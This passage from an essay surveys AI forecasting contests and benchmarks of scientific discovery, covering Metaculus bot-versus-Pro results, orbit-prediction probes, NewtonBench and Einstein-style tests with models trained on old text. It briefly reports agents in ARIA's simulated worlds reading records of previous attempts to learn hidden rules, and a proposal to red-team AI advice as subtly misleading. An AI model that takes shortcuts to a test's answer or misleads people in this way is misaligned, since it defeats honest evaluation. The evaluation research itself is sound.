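Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs the more recent comparison. It gives the same questions to AI bots and to its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records, and hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots it chose.

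Metaculus compares the two teams using a logarithmic score instead of a squared-error score. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. A score of −20 would mean, for example, that the bots gave 49% to an outcome the Pros gave 60%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) added the newest season to the series.

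| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

The Pros have never lost, but their lead in the last two seasons is too small to distinguish from luck. Good Judgment's July article cited as reassurance a Metaculus statement that the Pros led "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results have made that statement out of date. Individual Pros still do well. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

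Top forecasters now use language models for research, so the contest is not quite between people and machines. If a Pro forecaster reads an AI summary before settling on 35%, his forecast is a joint effort, and the contest doesn't measure how much of its accuracy is due to him.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, while the contest was still running.

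The win is a milestone but weak evidence that AI forecasts better than the best people. Metaculus had warned about earlier Cups that the bots' results against top forecasters could be noise because the samples were small. With hundreds of entrants, the top places go to those who were both good and lucky. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and they compete for a share of $5,000. The rules also reward whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which favors a program that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

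Cost and time matter more than any of these margins. Hindustan Times reports that a prediction from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. For someone who needs a probability within hours, AI systems already have an epistemic advantage over any team of experts she could assemble in time.

### Predicting the results of studies

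Researchers can run a similar contest on science by asking forecasters to predict the results of studies they haven't seen. These questions test expert knowledge more directly than most forecasting questions do, since a neuroscientist ought to have a sense of how an experiment in her field will turn out.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test that pairs recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with altered versions. Each altered version keeps the background and methods but changes the result, such as a brain region becoming less active instead of more. The task was to pick the real abstract. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the text of the two versions and counted the better-predicted one as its choice. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 human experts averaged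 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

Choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than predicting a result before anyone has written it down, and an altered result may not fit the rest of the text. Luo and colleagues found that the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result. The models were therefore also using the background and methods, rather than judging those sentences alone, but this doesn't show that they understand brains.

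Follow-up work makes the models' success look less like reasoning. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained a very small model, with 124 million parameters, on neuroscience papers alone, and it reached the experts' level. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) then trained models on scientific text written backwards. These models did as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text, and better than the experts. A model trained on reversed text probably isn't following the papers' arguments. It seems more likely that the neuroscience literature contains strong patterns in which findings go with which methods, and that models learn more of these patterns, which are still useful knowledge of the field, than any person has time to learn by reading.

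In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They asked GPT-4 to play many different imaginary Americans answering the surveys, some of whom had seen a persuasive message, for example, and some of whom hadn't. The predicted effect was the difference between the groups' average answers. Predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in GPT-4's training text. They were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

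A correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the real effects, so doubling every prediction wouldn't change it, and GPT-4 did exaggerate the effects. Most of the human forecasters in the main comparison were members of the public, not social scientists. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with experts on a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. In this one study, GPT-4 tied with the experts. Its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

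In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked people and models which of two ideas for solving the same AI research problem would score higher in tests. All 1,585 test pairs came from papers published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 other pairs and let it search for related papers. It was right 77% of the time on the full test set. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while the 25 experts scored 48.9%, about what guessing would give.

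Those two percentages would correspond to 29 and 22 right answers out of 45, and a gap of seven on so few pairs could easily be partly luck. Without the extra training, OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. The trained system's skill therefore seems to have come from studying thousands of past outcomes, which no AI researcher gets to do, and not from general intelligence. Models released since may not need the extra training. On unpublished ideas, the trained system scored 63.6%, lower than on published ones but still above chance.

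### What a good score leaves out

Most of these contests use questions that resolve within weeks or months. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the average gap between prediction and answer was 38 days. ForecastBench includes questions with longer horizons, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that those resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. A contest that Metaculus is hosting for 2027 will have about 35 questions, with horizons of up to a year.

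Short-term accuracy may be little help in judging who is right about the long run. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists to predict the risks facing humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Yet the median specialist had given a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%.

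Contests also don't score the reasoning behind a prediction. LOOK-UP, the table of falling objects, would win a contest on falls already in its records. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040. The system gave 7% and several reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. The outcome in 2040 can be used to score the 7%, but not the reasons. Another forecaster who said 7% because most ambitious health projects fail would get the same score.

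An AI system can also win by reading faster and more widely. Telling the Future reports that one company's bot read Amharic election results from Ethiopia's electoral board and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Its author says such a system does research in half an hour that would take him a week. This is a real advantage in forecasting, but the bot may be better informed about Ethiopia without having a better theory of Ethiopian politics. An organiser could separate better information from better understanding by giving both sides the same documents and plenty of time to read them.

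Policy questions need more than a forecast of what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional forecasts (if the Democrats win, will the economy be weak?) from causal ones (would a Democratic victory weaken it?). A weak economy might be the reason the Democrats win, in which case the victory predicts a weak economy without causing it. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Cassi says it is confident in its own conditional forecasts, but this is a company's claim about its own product. Causal forecasts are even harder to check because we can observe only one outcome of an election. To test them, the institute is trying the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

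### Reaching questions that won't resolve

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to reward careful forecasts of things nobody will observe, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. Two skilled groups work separately, and each forecaster's score depends on how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she thinks the other group is trying hard to be accurate, her best strategy is to do the same. On questions whose outcomes became known, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes. The researchers then had two teams of superforecasters estimate how different policies would change the number of Covid deaths.

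Scoring forecasters on how closely they match a skilled group's forecasts is a good way to get effort out of people, but like any score for agreement with experts, it can't show that an AI system forecasts better than they do. If the true chance of an event is 90% and the skilled group says 40%, a system that can work out both numbers will answer 40%, because that answer earns the best score. Using two AI systems as each other's reference group wouldn't help much if they make the same mistakes.

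Another approach is to score the reasons written for each forecast. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used software to analyse what forecasters of differing skill had written. The best forecasters referred more often to comparable past cases and did more to weigh conflicting views. Because the forecasters didn't know what the software would look for, these habits are signs of skill in people, but they would be poor evidence of skill in a model trained to display them.

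Companies have begun to grade AI systems' reasoning directly. Stair AI (2026), which sells software for recording such reasoning, had 56 AI agents bet on the football World Cup and checked whether their bets followed from their stated beliefs, among other things. In 24% of bets, the agent went against the outcome its reasoning most supported. The check is useful, but passing it shows only that a system acts on what it writes, which may still be wrong.

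In an essay on AI and knowledge for Forethought, Finnveden proposes using forecasts that can be checked to learn how to judge those that can't. He expects AI systems to have so much practice data for predicting the next day's news that they will rely on hunches nobody can put into words. Questions that resolve in one to twelve months provide less data, but enough to compare methods. For example, researchers would tell some systems to argue from analogy and others to start from historical frequencies, check that they did so, and see which forecast better. People would then know which kinds of argument to trust on more distant questions, where they have to judge the arguments themselves.

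He wants the lessons in a form people can read. A lesson such as "arguments from analogy tend to work badly" could carry over to a forecast about 2050, unlike a 100,000-word prompt that gives good results for no apparent reason. He would also have a second team make AI advice on the medium-range questions as subtly misleading as possible. If people with that advice make terrible forecasts and don't notice, they have little reason to trust their judgment of AI arguments about the distant future.

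There are some rough results of the kind Finnveden wants. Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its autumn 2025 tournament and found that, among the prizewinners, bots that carefully worked out historical frequencies tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.38). In two separate experiments, prompts built around Bayesian updating, the textbook rule for revising probabilities, did worse than other prompts. The samples were small, and bots that calculate frequencies may have more careful makers, so testing whether the method itself helps would require assigning methods at random.

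Contests that last months are weak evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. If some arrangement has a 1% chance of ending each month, it has a 97% chance of lasting three months but only a 3% chance of lasting thirty years. Favoring the status quo could therefore earn excellent scores in a four-month contest but give badly wrong forecasts for 2056.

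The usual forecasting rules may already be failing for AI progress. Astral Codex Ten says that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. It suggests that starting from historical frequencies may work less well here than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing power. Some of the specialists it consulted regard these underestimates as a single large, correlated error and expect forecasters to do better from now on. Finnveden would like to test forecasting rules over longer periods with models trained only on old text, which could "forecast" decades that have already happened.

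## Whether good predictors contain an explanation

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets follow ellipses with the sun at one focus. He could then predict where a planet would be, though no one could yet explain what kept it on its course. Newton later derived the ellipses from gravity. An AI system could do well in prediction contests by finding a pattern, as Kepler did, or by having an explanation, as Newton did, and its score would look the same.

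Sometimes two laws predict the same observations, so accurate predictions can't show which law is at work. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object circling a fixed centre. The pull towards the centre could be 1/*r*², like gravity, or *r*, like a spring, where *r* is the distance from the centre. At a distance of 1 both pulls equal 1, so an object that starts there at the right speed follows the same circle at the same pace under either law. Even a perfect recording of a million laps wouldn't show which law applies. Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 would show it, because the pull there is 1/4 under the gravity-like law and 2 under the spring-like law.

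Yuan and Liu prove that, under fairly general assumptions, experimenters can recover a law to any desired accuracy only if, for each pair of candidate laws, some available experiment distinguishes the two. Planetary orbits distinguish gravity from the spring. Both forces produce ellipses, but gravity puts the sun at a focus and a spring would put it at the centre. A model that learns from elliptical orbits therefore has enough evidence to rule out the spring.

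### A model that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits, which Kepler described, also learns Newton's laws, which explain them. They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet stays where it is.

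To find out what the model had learned, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it generalises. Any set of examples fits many rules. Someone who sees 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16, because she is doubling, or with 14, because she is adding 2, then 4, then 6. A learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others is its *inductive bias*. In their *inductive bias probe*, they fine-tune a model (train it a little further) on a small new task and then examine how it extends the examples to new cases.

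In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion depends only on its *state*, which here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small tasks in which the right answer was a simple function of the state. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for orbits with similar states. The fine-tuned model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

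They also fine-tuned the model on thousands of simulated systems to predict the strength of the sun's pull. They used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity that the model's predictions implied. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, calling each sample a galaxy. In the formulas below, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun.

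| Source of the predictions | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Model, galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Model, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Model, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| Model, galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Model, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

The formulas have nothing in common with Newton's law or with each other, and three of them leave out distance. The search method didn't cause these results. When Vafa and colleagues gave the true states to a very simple learner, which predicts from the two most similar cases it has seen, the same search found Newton's law in all five galaxies.

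Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn enough about the board to choose legal moves. Models trained on lists of moves chose legal ones more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the whole board, they often produced a board with pieces in the wrong places but the same legal moves as the real one. The probe is also useful in practice, because models that did better on it tended to do better on new tasks, such as identifying which player has more pieces.

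Vafa and colleagues conclude that a model can be excellent at prediction while relying on rules of thumb that don't carry over to new tasks. They tested a network with 109 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, trained only on coordinates. Their result doesn't show that a larger system, or one that reads physics books and runs experiments, would fail in the same way. Their probe also needs a theory to test against, so it can show that a model doesn't generalise according to Newton's laws, but not what the model does instead.

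They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's path and the strength of the force at ten points, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the values at the other points. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, so they probably failed to recognise where it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

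*NewtPhys* (2026) reports that researchers could read the direction of gravity in a scene from the internal values of networks trained on huge numbers of images. The researchers' estimates of gravity's strength became much worse when it differed from Earth's. Since the training images showed only Earth's gravity, the networks had little chance to learn that its strength can vary.

### Was the law there all along?

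Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge the probe is meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and estimated the force from a weighted sum of its internal values. On unfamiliar solar systems, the correlation between these estimates and the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Estimates made directly from the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to estimate. A symbolic regression on the estimates found a 1/*r*² term, but also an extra term that isn't in Newton's law.

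Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original network predicted badly, and its internal values contained almost no information about the gas's energy. Fine-tuning raised the correlation with the true energy from 0.21 to 0.71, presumably by adding information the original network lacked.

Internò and colleagues blame the damage in the orbit experiment on narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always the same. This explanation fits Vafa and colleagues' test on our solar system, which has only one star, but it fits the five strange formulas less well because those came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems whose stars had different masses.

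Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the original model was trained. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were adjacent. The network learned only a rough map of space, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to discover a law about distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

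They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, the network's internal values encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, it was the other way round. The reason is that, over a short interval, a planet roughly repeats its last step, with a small change due to the sun's pull:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

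A network given only two positions has almost no curve to extend, so it has to compute the acceleration. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two networks by their predictions would therefore have favored the one that fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, over the one that computes acceleration, as Newton did.

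Liu and colleagues' result is also a reason for caution about the correlation of 0.91. Their ellipse-fitting network still encoded the force fairly well, with an *R*² of about 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. A network can therefore contain information about the force even if it mainly works some other way. Similarly, someone could work out the phases of the moon from a tide table, although the table doesn't calculate tides from the moon's pull. Internò and colleagues have shown that failure after fine-tuning doesn't prove the law was absent, but they haven't shown that the network used the law to make its predictions. How much that matters depends partly on whether understanding consists in what a system has inside or in what it can do.

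### Asking for the theory itself

The researchers in both replies knew what to look for, because Newton had already found the law. On a subject where nobody knows the answer, they wouldn't know which quantity to read out. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) also objects that studying a model's insides explains the model and not the world. It would be more useful if the AI system wrote down a theory that people could read.

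Psychologists often write theories of choice as short programs. For a person choosing between two slot machines, a program might keep an estimate of each machine's payout, adjust it after every win or loss, and usually pick the machine with the higher estimate. Castro and colleagues (2025) compared such programs written by language models with researchers' own models of human and animal choice, testing both on held-out data (choices not used to fit either). *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes this work as part of an effort to automate proposing scientific models of behaviour.

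This kind of comparison tests how well a program predicts, so nobody has to judge whether it sounds insightful. Researchers can also read the program afterwards. Suppose a model-written program predicts better because its estimate for a machine fades when the player ignores that machine for a while. A psychologist can find the line of code responsible and design an experiment to check whether people really forget in that way.

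*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) applies the idea to mistakes. The researchers took wrong answers that people and AI systems had given to ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule for transforming coloured grids. They gave a language model a program that solves the puzzle and asked it to make a few edits so that the program would produce the wrong answer. They collected 93,855 such programs for people's answers to 723 puzzles. An edited program might show that someone had reflected a shape instead of rotating it. But several edits can lead to the same wrong grid, and the language model had the wrong answer before it wrote the program. A stronger test would be whether the program predicts the same person's mistake on the next puzzle.

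A predictor that nobody can understand may still help people find a theory they can understand. Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) call a foundation model of human cognition, is a language model trained further on records of psychology experiments. They have used it to find a new, readable model of how people make a certain kind of decision. A good predictor helps because it gives researchers an idea of how much is left to explain. If, for example, a psychologist's rule predicted 70% of people's choices and Centaur predicted 80%, the rule would be missing some regularity, and she could look for it in the choices that only Centaur got right. Some of what she found might be uninteresting, such as a habit of pressing the same key twice.

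Critics object to treating Centaur itself as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism, and adds that the same method could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same outputs, so matching people's choices can't show that Centaur works as people do. These are good objections to calling Centaur an explanation, but much weaker objections to using it to find one, because psychologists can test the resulting rule without assuming anything about Centaur.

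### Discovering laws in altered worlds

Asking an AI system to discover the law of gravity is a poor test of discovery, because the system has already read about the law. NewtonBench avoids this problem by altering a known law in each task. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the benchmark has 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. In one task, gravity might weaken with distance at an unfamiliar rate. The system chooses two masses and a distance, receives the force between them, and repeats this until it is ready to submit a formula or has used up its experiments. In the harder tasks, the law is part of a larger system and the measurements reveal it only indirectly.

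The main score is the share of laws that the system recovers. A language model judges whether the submitted formula has the same form as the hidden one, ignoring the values of constants (*LLM-AutoSciLab*, 2026). So the benchmark relies on a judge, but comparing two formulas is much easier than assessing an insight.

The most recent results come from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which introduces EpiCompass, software that makes a language model record its hypotheses and which experiments support or contradict each one. The model must check its answer against the whole record before submitting it. With three fairly light models, including Gemini-3.7-Flash, EpiCompass recovered more laws on NewtonBench than the best of the other methods tested, by up to 19.9%. This is a relative gain, so it would raise a score of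 50% to about 60%.

Yu and colleagues also examined why an agent without EpiCompass failed. Its most common error on NewtonBench was making claims that its data didn't support, for example by misreading a measurement. In about a quarter of the failures, it identified evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. This agent, at least, seems to have had more trouble handling evidence than writing formulas.

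NewtonBench also tells the system which quantities matter, though working that out is often a large part of a discovery. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a more open design. Its ordinary scene is a room with three movable balls and a grey tile that does nothing, and each of 14 other basic scenes changes one physical law. A system exploring one of these rooms has to notice what is odd before measuring it. A perfect score on either benchmark would show only that a system can find laws of this kind. To show that the system is better than physicists at finding them, researchers would have to give physicists the same tasks and the same number of experiments.

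### Accuracy weighed against length

The organisers of a benchmark know the true law, but in real science nobody does, so researchers usually compare theories by how accurately they predict new data and how long or complicated they are. Length matters because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost anything. For example, a formula with ten adjustable numbers can always be found that exactly fits ten measurements taken at different times, but its prediction of the eleventh will often be badly wrong.

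One way to combine the two is to count how much information it takes to write down the theory and then correct its errors. This is known as *minimum description length*. In the example of the falling objects, suppose LOOK-UP needs 20 bits for each fall it records, while EQUATION needs 100 bits for the formula, plus 5 bits per fall to correct for air resistance. LOOK-UP is shorter for five falls, at 100 bits against 125, but EQUATION is much shorter for a hundred, at 600 bits against 2,000.

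A short formula isn't necessarily an explanation. The formula for galaxy 2, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), is shorter than Newton's law, but the searches on the other galaxies found different formulas, so it doesn't describe even the model's own predictions in general. A formula's length also depends on the operations available. Vafa and colleagues' search could use sines and cosines freely. If it had needed to build them from multiplication and addition, most of those formulas would have been very long.

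Within these limits, researchers can use the measure to test which of two explanations is better. If an AI system and a group of psychologists each write a short program to predict the same kind of choice, other researchers can fit both programs to data from half of the participants and see which predicts the other half better. This works where there are many similar cases and people agree on what to measure, as in much of physics and in experiments on choice. It is little help in explaining a single event, such as the fall of the Roman Republic.

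A formula can also be short and accurate without identifying a cause. In 1885 Johann Balmer found that the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible light are 364.5 × *n*² / (*n*² − 4) nanometres, where *n* is 3, 4, 5 and so on. For *n* = 3 this gives 656 nanometres, which is hydrogen's red line. The formula also worked for lines that Balmer hadn't used, but it didn't explain why hydrogen emits this light. Niels Bohr explained it in 1913 with a theory in which the electron jumps between orbits around the nucleus. His theory also predicted that the wavelengths would be about a quarter as long if the nucleus had twice the charge. Balmer's formula can't predict this because it has no term for the charge.

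The measure can even favour the wrong law. On Yuan and Liu's circular orbit, the gravity and spring laws predict equally well, but the spring law has the shorter formula. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Researchers can reduce this problem by changing something and scoring theories on how well they predict the result, as *Model Discovery Agent* does with experimental conditions that the system hasn't seen. Astronomers and historians can rarely make such changes, so they have to look for ones that happened naturally or by chance.

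A theory can pass such a test without explaining everything about its subject. Newton's law of gravitation passes, but Newton admitted he didn't know what causes gravity.

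## Tests in which the answer is hidden from the system

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test in which developers would train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity. Albert Einstein used this theory in 1915 to explain gravity in a way Newton hadn't been able to. According to the theory, matter curves space and time, and a falling object follows the straightest path available through them.

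Physicists have been testing general relativity for a century, so judges can compare the system's theory with one they know to be deep. Forecasting contests also rely on answers the contestants haven't seen, but this test requires an explanation rather than the prediction of an event.

The Einstein Test is a more detailed version of the idea. Developers submit their system, including its design and training procedure, and a committee of experts secretly chooses a past breakthrough. The system receives only a curated dataset of what people knew before that breakthrough and some guidance about which problem to work on. It can request experimental results, which the experts supply if the experiment was possible at the time. The run ends when the system reports success or gives up. To pass, it must produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

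The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cutoff date. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind describes how Einstein reached general relativity. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling off a roof feels no gravity, and that acceleration mimics gravity. Finding the right equations took him until November 1915. A system trained on everything up to 1911 could therefore read the central idea in Einstein's own papers, and would only have to find the mathematics. A cutoff of 1904 would make the test much harder.

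### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained language models from scratch on old text alone. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1900. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites his project, Machina Mirabilis, as an attempt at Hassabis's test. GPT-1900's training text also lacks special relativity (1905), which the model would have to make up for.

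The largest of these models with a published description is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. General relativity was published before that cutoff, so it can't serve as a test for talkie, but the developers suggest checking whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as those in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

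In a more modest test so far, the researchers showed their models a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. The best result showed a small amount of real reasoning about something the model had never read about. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

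*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913, and compares it with the other two models. The table gives each model's score on hard grade-school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%, and the share of historical events it could give correct information about.

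| Model | Text up to | Science questions | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

A small modern model, Qwen3-4B, got 51.6% on the same science questions. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing, so if it wrote a sentence resembling one of Einstein's principles, luck or a hint in the prompt would be a more likely explanation than insight.

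### Finding out what leaked

The last column of the table should contain only zeros, because a correct answer about an event after the cutoff is a sign of leakage.

One way to look for leakage is to measure how improbable a model rates descriptions of dated events. This measure is called surprise. A letter that the model gave a probability of 1/2 counts as one bit of surprise, and a letter it gave 1/4 counts as two. Levine and colleagues measured surprise on nearly 5,000 events from a New York Times feature. The model talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprise rose around each historical model's cutoff but stayed roughly flat for a modern model.

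An average can hide a few leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly what each event was and when it happened. They dropped events whose descriptions gave away the year and those that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern model, got wrong, which left 1,744. The same Gemini model graded the answers. The table uses the more lenient of two marking schemes, which doesn't require the right year. Under the stricter one, TypewriterLM answered correctly on 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it, which is about one event.

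These leaks are probably larger than they look, because the models retain little of their training text. TypewriterLM produced correct information about only a fifth of the events that its training text was supposed to cover. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its 0.6% for later events suggests that about 3% of them were somewhere in its training text. The true share could be higher, since leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall.

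Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records. A journal's record may be dated to the year the series began, so later volumes can pass a filter for old books. This could invalidate an Einstein test. The Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, for example, began in 1665 and in 1920 printed the eclipse measurements that made general relativity famous. Questions about dated events may also miss the most important leaks, since a single lecture on curved space would help the system more than a list of presidents.

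Knowledge can also leak in after the main training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. The modern model Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded talkie's practice answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this training. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models had written freely. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM, under which each training answer could contain only words from the pre-1913 passage it was based on, plus some common function words. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, rightly insist that the boundary must hold in the system people use, not only in the base model.

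Systems that can run programs may find the hidden answer without solving the problem. The British research funder ARIA (2026) tests AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules. In early runs, some agents tried to read records of previous attempts when they could see them, which is a quicker way to learn the rules than doing experiments.

### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling a leading model to answer as if the year were 1911 would be much cheaper, but such instructions often fail. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports a test of them on three models. The instructions worked on about 82.5% of questions that asked directly about a later fact, such as who was president in a given year, but on only 19.2% of questions where the later fact mattered indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics would take place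 in 2020, as planned. Models tended to say 2021 because their training data covered the postponement, even though the prompt didn't mention the pandemic.

Models that reason at length before answering did better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them and OpenAI's o3 on about half. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains, largest on indirect questions, from prompts that make a model recall its knowledge before answering.

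The method would still be flawed if models scored better on these questions. A model can work out that someone in 2018 would say 2020, and give that answer, without having forgotten anything. Acting ignorant is enough for a question with two possible answers, but an Einstein test depends on where the model's ideas come from. A model that has learned that space is curved may be more inclined to try Riemann's geometry, and neither the model nor the testers could tell how much that knowledge contributed.

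### Discoveries without their names

Another approach lets the model keep its knowledge but disguises the problem. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) develops a framework for this. In an early description, Mishra and colleagues proposed removing the technical terms from landmark discoveries and presenting them as conceptual puzzles. A puzzle based on natural selection, for instance, might describe objects that copy themselves with small errors when there is room for only a few of them.

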